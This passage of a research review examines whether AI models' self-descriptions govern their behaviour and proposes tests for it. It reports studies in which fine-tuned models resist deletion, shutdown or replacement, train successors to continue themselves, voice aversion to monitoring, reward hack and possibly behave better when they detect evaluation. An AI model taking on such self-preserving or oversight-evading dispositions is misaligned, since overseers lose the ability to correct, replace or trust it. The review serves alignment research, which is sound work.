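Like confidence, going off topic concerns the current task, not what kind of agent the model is. The question in the prompt sets the topic, so a model can detect that it has started writing about body positions and return to probability without representing itself as an assistant that usually stays focused.

The abstention study measured something closer to a standing trait. GPT-4o needed much more confidence than Gemma before it would answer, a difference in caution comparable to a difference in attitude to risk. But Kumaran and colleagues inferred these confidence thresholds from the models' choices. A model could apply a threshold of 77% to every question without representing how cautious it is, just as a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without representing that it keeps rooms warm.

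## Experiments that train a model on statements about itself

Developers can try to give a model a lasting trait by training it on text that describes the trait. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on text stating, for example, that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When the researchers prompted the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German.

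Later experiments trained a model on statements about itself or about AI systems in general. This training can clearly change the model's later choices, but it is much less clear whether the model still uses the statements when it makes those choices.

### Five answers to what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho trained five open models to identify with one of five things: their weights, their running process and its current context (the "instance"), their model family, their goal or their preferences. For each of the five, they assembled 1,200 short dialogues that paired a question about identity with a reply based on a definition of that identity. Under the weights definition, anything with the same weights is the model, changing the weights produces a different individual, and the model ends when no copy exists. Another AI model screened out any dialogues that expressed preferences, intentions or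 actions.

The researchers then sent the model proposals, each of which would end one of the five things. For example, one would replace the weights and delete every old copy, and another would restart the running process. In each message, they told the model that both arrangements met the team's requirements and asked it to approve or decline the proposal.

Hao and Ho report that models became more likely to reject the operation that would end their own "I". The reported increases are 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the instance, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. Hao and Ho describe these as changes from the original models, but averaging their results for individual models gives different figures, which the table shows. The reported increases are much closer to the gap between models trained on one answer and models trained on the other four.

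| What the operation ends | Rejected by original models | Rejected by models trained to identify with it | Rejected by models trained on the other four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Instance | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

The last column gives the fairest comparison, because those models had the same kind of training and differed only in what they learned about "I". By that measure, the content of the self-description mattered in all five cases, though only slightly for goals.

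However, models that identified with their goal or their preferences defended them no more than the original models had. Training on three of the other four answers made models much more willing to give up their preferences, and training them to identify with their preferences mostly prevented this.

The averages for the original models are also uncertain. Before training, gpt-oss-120b refused to decide in most cases about weights, goals and preferences. The 29% average for the instance depends heavily on Gemma 4, which is recorded as rejecting the restart every time. The other four averaged about 12%.

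Resistance to the remaining operations fell in 14 of 20 cases, so the training did not make models generally more protective of themselves. The main exception was a plan to retire the model family. Models that identified with their instance or their preferences rejected it about 33 points more often than the original models.

The result was clearer when the researchers asked which parts of the current setup a second deployment should keep. Models that identified with their weights ranked the exact weights first in about 90% of responses, compared with 5% for the original models.

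### Replacement by an identical copy

If a model is its weights, it survives as long as a copy of them exists somewhere, but if it is one running process, it ends when that process ends, even if the weights survive. To test whether models would act on this difference, Hao and Ho proposed shutting down the current deployment, deleting its weights and handing its work to a substitute.

When the substitute was an identical deployment, the original models approved 47% of the time. Models that identified with their weights or family approved 74% of the time, those that identified with their preferences 84%, those that identified with their goal 95%, and those that identified with their instance 11%. When the substitute was an unrelated model, the original models approved 58% of the time, the instance group 5%, and the other four groups between 13% and 52%.

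The increase over the original models was uneven. In Qwen, for example, approval of the identical substitute fell from 83% to between 36% and 78% in the first four groups. But with each of those four self-descriptions, all five models showed higher approval of the identical substitute than of the unrelated one. The original models did not show this pattern.

Models in the first four groups approved making an extra copy of themselves 42% to 53% of the time, up from 15%, although the definitions don't settle whether more copies would be good. Part of the increase came from a greater willingness to copy anything, since approval for copying an unrelated deployment rose from 0% to between 16% and 29%. The gap between the two approval rates grew only from 15 percentage points to between 20 and 27.

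Hao and Ho also asked models how to configure a successor. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to train it as a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of responses, compared with 4% for the original models. The researchers describe this as going against the operator's instruction, but in the scenario the model is told that it is deciding how to configure the successor, and is not told to make the successor follow the operator.

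### Claims of consciousness and everyday reactions

James Chua, Jan Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to claim consciousness and found that the models also expressed an aversion to monitoring and a desire for persistent memory. According to Hao and Ho, the models also expressed new preferences about shutdown, deletion of their weights and autonomy. A claim to be conscious does not logically imply an objection to being monitored. The models may have drawn the connection from human writing, in which conscious beings usually dislike surveillance and want to go on existing.

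Training on questionnaire answers can have similar effects. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on questionnaires that psychologists use to study narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Training on as few as 36 items changed the models' moral choices as well as their descriptions of themselves.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the behavior that differs most from the text used to train it. They trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each of six sets expressed one belief, that the speaker is incapable, capable, worthless, worthy, unlovable or lovable. The replies rarely stated the belief outright, and words naming it appeared in at most 1.2% of them.

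The researchers then gave some of the models factual questions with the option to answer "I don't know". On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version chose this option 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one. Without the option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly, so the training had changed their willingness to answer rather than their knowledge.

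Wu and colleagues had predicted this effect from a theory of how people's beliefs about themselves affect them, and it appeared in all five sets of models they tested. They had also predicted that "worthless" models would be less likely to state a need of their own, and this was true in all five sets as well.

But most of the 17 behavioral measures did not follow the theory as closely. Several changed in the same way whichever negative belief the model was trained on. In Gemma, the "incapable" belief made "I don't know" answers more common by 12 points, and the other two negative beliefs did so by 6 to 7 points. The training text therefore affected behavior well beyond its subject, but general negativity may explain part of the effect.

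### Documents about how AI systems behave

Training text can also describe AI systems in the third person. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled experiment of this kind in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of several million invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI acts as its developers would want in one model's documents and against their wishes in the other's, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

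Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, such as making a successor model loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Some questions had matching documents about similar situations, and the researchers held back the other questions. The table shows how often each model chose the action its developers would not want.

| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
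|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The two models in the last rows are the best-controlled comparison, because both were trained on additional documents about the same kinds of decision, and those documents differed mainly in what the AI did. The models' choices differed by 42 points on the matching questions and 34 on the held-out ones. The held-out result matters more, because a model might answer a matching question by recalling a similar story. The documents about badly behaved AI had no effect on held-out questions, so the evidence that bad descriptions cause bad behavior is much weaker.

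Some of the effect survived later training. All the models went through the same training to be helpful and safe. When then given a prompt that encouraged such behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made the unwanted choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers had the resources to train each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

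Other experiments suggest the same thing. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to do this could make reward hacking more or less common, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles a developer wants its model to follow. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which principles their documents described.

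These descriptions have not protected models from every kind of later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, but a model that learned to reward hack still became misaligned more broadly. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

### Shaping a disposition and governing it

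The content of a self-description can therefore affect a model's later dispositions. Hao and Ho, Wu and colleagues, and Tice and colleagues compared models whose training differed mainly in content, and behavior usually moved in the direction the content suggested. A change in behavior alone would not show that the content was the cause, because almost any fine-tuning can change behavior. For instance, when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior, the behavior moved away from the records.

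Researchers cannot always be sure that the content of the statements causes the change in behavior. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Training a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on that model's answers to questions about itself made the copy misaligned too, while self-reports from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. The paper acknowledges that this result may be due to subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. The problem is less serious in Hao and Ho's experiment, where a single outside model wrote the replies for all five groups.

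Even when a description's content shaped a disposition during training, the description does not necessarily govern that disposition when the model is used. Similarly, a pianist who learned a sonata from a score may now play it from memory. The score explains why she plays those notes, but taking it away would stop her only if she were still reading from it.

A model that learned to identify with its weights could resemble either pianist. Training might have separately made it more likely to say "I am my weights" and to decline proposals to delete them, as in the common-cause structure. Alternatively, the model might retrieve that description when it receives such a proposal, infer that deletion would end the model, and decline for that reason. The description would then affect each decision as the model makes it.

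Hao and Ho's models reasoned in writing before they chose, so some of this process may be visible in what they wrote. Researchers could find cases where a model wrote that it is its weights, replace that sentence with a different self-description, and let the model continue. If the decision changed, the written sentence was affecting it. If the decision stayed the same, an internal version of the description might still be affecting it.

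### Working out a definition

A model that draws on the description each time may still be doing little more than solving a puzzle. Under Hao and Ho's definition, the model ends when a certain condition is met, and the scenario describes an operation that meets it. To choose "decline", the model needs only the common assumption that one should not agree to one's own end. Similarly, a student can work out what a utilitarian should do in an exam question without living as one.

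Some of Hao and Ho's results support this reading. They asked three of the models to configure a successor for an unrelated deployment, and the trained versions made almost the same choices as they had for their own successor. A model that had learned to care about its own survival should have treated the two cases differently. These models may instead have learned a general view about what an AI system is and what its successor should inherit.

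Wu and colleagues found something similar when they presented the same reactions as the thoughts of a person called Sam. The training kept about 75% to 80% of its effect on the questionnaire. Models also changed their judgments about themselves, Sam and a third person by similar amounts. Training a model on the reactions as its own replies had some additional effect, but most of what the model learned was not specifically about itself.

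The "I don't know" answers are harder to dismiss as puzzle-solving, because the factual questions did not mention ability or confidence. Tice and colleagues' test is closer to Hao and Ho's, since it asks a model to choose between two described actions, and the model might choose by predicting what a typical AI would do. Hao and Ho note that their models had no tools and no access to their own weights. A better test of conduct would give a model a long maintenance job that includes a routine step deleting its old weights, and would not ask whether it approves. If the model skipped or delayed that step more often than models trained on other self-descriptions, the training would have changed its conduct as well as its answers to questions about identity.

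### Removing the description afterwards

To find out whether a model's self-description still affects its behavior after training, researchers could remove the description and measure the behavior again. Models that identify with their weights reject deletion 71% of the time, compared with 24% for models trained on other self-descriptions. Researchers could ablate the internal directions that distinguish "I am my weights" from the other answers, then check that the models no longer describe themselves this way however the question is worded. If the models still rejected deletion about 71% of the time, the description would have shaped the disposition during training but would no longer control it. If the rate fell toward 24%, the rejections would depend on something the description also needs.

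More fine-tuning would be a poor way to remove the self-description, because it could change the behavior directly or just stop the model from reporting a self-representation it still has. Ablation involves no new training, but it can remove too much. For example, if it made models approve every proposal, rejections would fall for a reason unrelated to their self-representation. As a control, the researchers could ablate the directions for a different self-description and check that the rejections continue.

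Wu and colleagues came closest to this test. They removed from each adapter the part specific to its belief, then measured how often the model's questionnaire choices expressed that belief rather than one of the two others of the same kind (positive or negative). Choosing at random would give 33.3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 51.1% to 44.8%, about a third of the way to chance. It fell by a similar proportion in Qwen and less in Gemma. Removing the part specific to another belief made little difference.

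The result shows that some of the belief depends on an identifiable part of the adapter. But the researchers measured the belief with questionnaire choices, which are mostly self-descriptions, so the result does not show whether other behavior depends on the same part. To test this, they could repeat the removal more thoroughly on the models trained to sound incapable, then ask the factual questions again. If a model no longer described itself as incapable but still said "I don't know" just as often, that habit would no longer depend on the belief.

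## What evidence would show that a self-description governs behavior

A model's self-description may govern its behavior if changing the description, or the internal state behind it, also changes the behavior. But there are usually other possible explanations for the change, which the six tests below are meant to rule out. The main example is a model that has learned to prefer sure payments to gambles and calls itself cautious.

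### Accuracy about this model in particular

A model passes the accuracy test if its answers about itself predict its behavior better than both its answers about AI systems in general and other models' answers about themselves. It fails if its general answers predict its behavior just as well, as Blandfort and Pawar found for ordinary models.

The usual confound is behavior that models share, which can look like self-knowledge. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, the average measured behavior of other models correlated at 0.53 with a model's own behavior, more than twice the correlation for the model's best predictions about itself. Chance can also look like self-knowledge. During development, the researchers saw signs in tests of tool misuse and academic ability that models knew themselves better than they knew other models. On the questions held out for the final test, this advantage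 was −0.11 for tool misuse and 0.03 for academic ability.

Passing this test shows only that the model's reports match its behavior, and a model that fails may still be governed by its self-description, since even an inaccurate one can guide choices. The test is still useful because a pass suggests that the model has information about itself in particular, which researchers can then try to change in the other tests.

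### Changing the self-representation alone

In the editing test, researchers change the model's self-representation from "cautious" to "risk-seeking" and leave the other causes of its caution unchanged. The model passes if it then gambles more, and fails if it calls itself risk-seeking but chooses as before. Kocielnik and colleagues got roughly the second result when they steered models with descriptions of risk-takers.

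Researchers also need to check that the edit changed the self-description. Hao and Ho checked the self-descriptions they trained into models by asking each model whether an identical deployment was also itself. The original models said yes in fewer than 1% of answers. Models trained to identify with their weights said yes in 70%, and models trained to identify with a single running process never did, as the definitions implied.

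The usual confound in the editing test is an edit that changes how the model represents risk in general. To reduce this problem, researchers could record the model's average activations while it reads four kinds of text, which describe either the model or another person as either risky or cautious. They could then calculate

v = (model risky − model cautious) − (person risky − person cautious)

Anything that represents risk in the same way for both cancels out. But the network might store the trait and its owner as two separate pieces of information that add together. In that case everything cancels, and v is close to zero even though the network represents whom each text describes.

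Another check is to have the model choose on behalf of a client whose attitude to risk is stated in the prompt. An edit that affects only the model's view of itself should not change these choices. If the model also starts gambling with a cautious client's money, the edit has probably changed how it evaluates gambles.

### Specificity to the trait

A model passes the specificity test if the edit changes the behavior that the description is about and little else. For example, an edit about risk should change the model's choices between lotteries but not the security of its code. The effect must also be larger than the effects of control vectors, both random ones and ones built from similar wording that doesn't describe the model.

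Showing that an edit has a larger effect than a few random vectors is not enough. An edit no different from eight random vectors would still have the largest effect of the nine one time in nine. Researchers therefore need more random vectors or a stricter threshold, such as the 3.5 standard deviations that Kocielnik and colleagues required.

The usual confound is a feature shared by the edit and the task. In the card game, for instance, much of the apparent effect of instructions to take risks came from cues to choose a large number. Some evidence suggests that more specific edits are possible, at least for self-reports. Bozoukov and colleagues removed from their risk vectors any component along their vectors for insecure code, and between 92% and 100% of the models' answers about risk still counted as self-aware.

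### An effect without a report

In the no-report test, the model passes if editing its internal self-representation still changes its choices when the prompt doesn't ask the model about itself and the output contains no self-description. If the edit changes its choices only when the conversation contains a self-description, the model fails. The written description might then govern the choices as part of the prompt, and there would be no evidence that the internal self-representation does so by itself.

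The most common confound is a self-report that researchers overlook. A model that reasons in writing may describe itself before it chooses. A prompt can also ask for a self-report that never appears in the output, as when Kumaran and colleagues told models to rate their confidence silently. Their steering experiment avoided both problems because the model answered with a single number and the prompt did not ask for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether confidence plays the same role in models that reason at length.

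### Returning after a push

In the recovery test, researchers continuously push the model's behavior away from its self-description. For example, they could add a vector that favors gambles to the activations of a model that calls itself cautious. The model passes if it moves back toward the safe option while the vector is still applied, and if ablating the self-representation prevents this recovery but ablating random directions does not. It fails if it keeps gambling, even if it changes its self-description to match by calling itself risk-seeking.

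Steering has to be strong enough to change the model's behavior but weak enough that the model can still recover. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the strength of their steering, recoveries were most common slightly below their standard strength. Much stronger steering made the output repetitive. Researchers who tried only one strength could miss a model's ability to recover.

Researchers also need a reliable way to recognize a recovery. McKenzie and colleagues tried using an AI judge to find answers that drifted back to the topic without an explicit restart. The judge's top-scoring cases averaged 8.2, but human raters gave them only 3.3, so the team did not use these scores. Lottery choices are easier to count because each one is either safe or not.

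The usual confound is text in the context window. A model might return to the safe option because it is imitating its earlier safe choices or a remark about being careful. Researchers can avoid this by starting a new conversation and applying the push from the beginning.

### New tasks and agentic settings

The transfer test repeats the edit on tasks that share no wording or answer format with the ones used to find it. Some should be agentic tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions, often with software tools. A model edited to see itself as risk-seeking might run an untested script on live data instead of trying it on a copy first. The model passes if the edit changes such choices as well as those about lotteries.

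In a long task, each action becomes part of the context for the next, so one early gamble could lead to several more even if the edit directly affected only the first. Researchers could separate these effects by letting the unedited model complete several steps before applying the edit.

Another confound is that a model may recognize a test and behave unusually well. Blandfort and Pawar found that several of the most advanced models hardly varied their behavior across conditions in agentic evaluations. They acknowledge that this consistency could reflect awareness of being evaluated rather than a stable disposition.

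### An invented experiment

In a hypothetical example, a cautious model takes the safe option in 80% of 1,000 new lotteries. Researchers edit its self-representation to "risk-seeking" and confirm with several differently worded questions that it now describes itself that way. They then restore the original model and use a separate vector to push it toward gambles. The lottery prompts contain no questions about the model itself.

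| Condition | Safe option chosen | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Edited, if reports only track behavior | 80% | A large effect of the edited state on these choices, unless a backup hides it |
| Edited, if the self-representation governs | 55% | Mere tracking, provided the edit changed nothing else |
| Random vector of the same length | 79% | A general disturbance of the activations as the cause of the fall to 55% |
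| Pushed toward gambles, at first | 50% | A push too weak to test recovery |
| Same push, later | 70% | A model that stays where researchers push it |
| Same push, later, self-representation ablated | 52% | A recovery that works without the self-representation |

With 1,000 lotteries in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two of these rates is about 2 percentage points. The differences between 79% and 80% and between 50% and 52% could easily be due to chance, but the 24-point gap between the edit and the random vector could not. With only 50 lotteries per condition, the standard error would be about 9 points, and even the 18-point difference between 70% and 52% would be uncertain.

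The pushed model regains 20 of the 30 points it lost, and ablation eliminates 18 of those 20. But ablation might have made the model less cautious overall without affecting its ability to recover. To find out, the researchers should check where the ablated model starts under the push. If it starts at 50% and only reaches 52%, it has almost entirely lost the ability to recover. If it starts at 32% and climbs to 52%, it still recovers 20 points, but from a lower starting point.

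The researchers would also have to ablate random directions and check that the model still recovers to about 70%. Even then, the experiment would cover only one kind of choice, so they would need to repeat it on other tasks.

### How existing studies compare

The table applies the tests to the main studies. A dash means the study does not address the test. Kumaran and colleagues studied confidence and McKenzie and colleagues studied going off topic, so for these two studies the table treats the relevant internal signal as if it were a self-representation.

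| Study | Accuracy | Editing | Specificity | No report | Recovery | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bozoukov and colleagues | Partly | – | – | – | – | – |
| Binder and colleagues | Meets | – | – | – | – | – |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | Partly | – | – | – | – | – |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Fails | – | – | – | – | – |
| Babu and colleagues | Fails | Partly | Fails | – | – | – |
| Kocielnik and colleagues (steering) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | – | – |
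| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Meets | – | – | – | Fails | – |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | Meets | – | – |
| McKenzie and colleagues | – | – | Partly | – | Partly | Partly |
| Hao and Ho | – | Partly | Meets | Partly | – | Partly |
| Wu and colleagues | – | Partly | Partly | Meets | – | Partly |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Binder and colleagues' models pass the accuracy test only for single answers, and only after special training. Babu and colleagues changed the text in a prompt rather than an internal state. This changed their models' choices, but another model's description had about as much effect as a model's own.

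The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest to passing the editing test. Steering the model toward high and low confidence had opposite effects on abstention, which general damage to the model would not explain. But the steering vector also represented how close the model was to abstaining, so the edit did not change confidence alone.

Hao and Ho have the best evidence of specificity, because they compared each self-description with four others taught in the same way. They only partly meet the criterion for editing, because they used training, and the one for transfer, because their models chose between written options and had no tools. Wu and colleagues' models said "I don't know" more often even when they weren't asked about their ability, but other negative beliefs had some of the same effect.

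### False positives

An edit can change a model's choices by damaging the model. In the invented experiment, the fall from 80% to 55% is also a move toward 50%, the rate for choosing at random. If a share d of the model's choices became random, it would take the safe option at a rate of

0.8(1 − d) + 0.5d

This equals 55% when d is about 0.83, so choosing randomly in five out of six lotteries would produce the same result as a self-description that governed behavior. The random-vector control makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a vector built from meaningful text may disrupt the network more than a random vector of the same length.

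Researchers could add lotteries in which one option is clearly worse, such as a choice between a certain 50 dollars and a coin flip to win 40. A model that chose at random five times out of six would take the worse option about 42% of the time. Researchers could also edit the self-representation in the opposite direction, to "extremely cautious". If the self-representation governs the choices, the rate of safe choices should rise above 80%. If the edit only makes the choices random, that rate would fall.

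Strong steering can cause this kind of damage. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered a model toward or away from altruism while it played games about sharing money. At high strengths, the model's final choices sometimes contradicted its stated reasoning, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Strong steering away from altruism even made its offers more generous. Ablation can cause similar damage. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the directions for wording and format from models' activations, the models' self-reports changed even without steering, so the removal may have disrupted the models' ability to answer the questionnaires at all.

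McKenzie and colleagues checked whether ablation had damaged the model by comparing the quality of its first attempts with and without it. The average score was 26.3 out of 100 before ablation and 27.4 after, so the ablation did not seem to make the model worse at answering in general.

An edit can also change the disposition along with the self-representation. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, steering toward altruism raised the model's average donation in one game from 15 dollars to as much as 55, and also changed how it justified its choices. The model may have seen itself as altruistic and acted accordingly, or the vector may have made giving more attractive and altruistic language more likely without changing the model's view of itself. Having the model give away a client's money, with the client's wishes stated in the prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

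### False negatives

A self-representation can govern behavior even if ablating it has no visible effect, because the network may have a backup. McKenzie and colleagues mention the "Hydra effect", in which later parts of a network compensate when researchers remove an earlier part. In the invented experiment, a backup could restore the safe rate to 70% after the ablation, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the self-representation played no role in the recovery.

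A similar problem arises if several directions carry parts of the same self-description. Kocielnik and colleagues took vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers and removed the components they shared with other families of vectors that changed self-reports. Removing the overlap with one family at a time left an average of 72% of the original vectors' effect on self-reports, while removing the overlap with all the other families together left 7%. Researchers who change a single direction may therefore leave much of the self-description intact. Removing many directions at once reduces this risk but is more likely to damage the model, so researchers need to remove an equal number of random directions as a control.

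An effect can also be hard to detect if the behavior has little room to change. Kumaran and colleagues excluded a Llama model from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Similarly, a model that already takes the safe option 99% of the time would be a poor choice for testing whether an edit can make it more cautious.

Finally, a self-description may govern some traits and not others. Suppose researchers test ten traits, and editing the self-representation changes behavior by 25 points for two of them and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 5 points, which they might dismiss as too small to matter. They should report each trait separately, and a positive result for risk should not count as evidence about honesty. A self-description can also govern a single trait only partly. In the invented experiment, the edited model still takes the safe option in 55% of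 lotteries, so the self-representation cannot be the only cause of its caution.

### What researchers can test now

The accuracy test is the easiest to run because it requires only questions and behavioral evaluations. Researchers can use it on closed models without access to activations. Blandfort and Pawar have released their code and measurements.

The easiest way to get direct evidence on whether a self-description governs behavior would be to run an approximate version of the editing test on a small open model fine-tuned to gamble. Kocielnik and colleagues did not steer models of this kind. Researchers could train a rank-1 adapter on lotteries, add the vectors built from descriptions of cautious people, and measure whether the model gambles less. If it did, they would still have to show that the vectors had not simply made gambles less attractive.

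A strict version of the editing test needs methods that do not yet exist. Researchers would have to locate a model's self-representation and confirm that an edit changed it and nothing else. They now infer what a model represents about itself mainly from its reports and choices, which are the two things the test is supposed to connect. The recovery test has the same problem because researchers must know what to ablate. Agentic settings are also difficult because a decision may develop over many steps. Kumaran and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know whether steering confidence is meaningful when a model's uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning.
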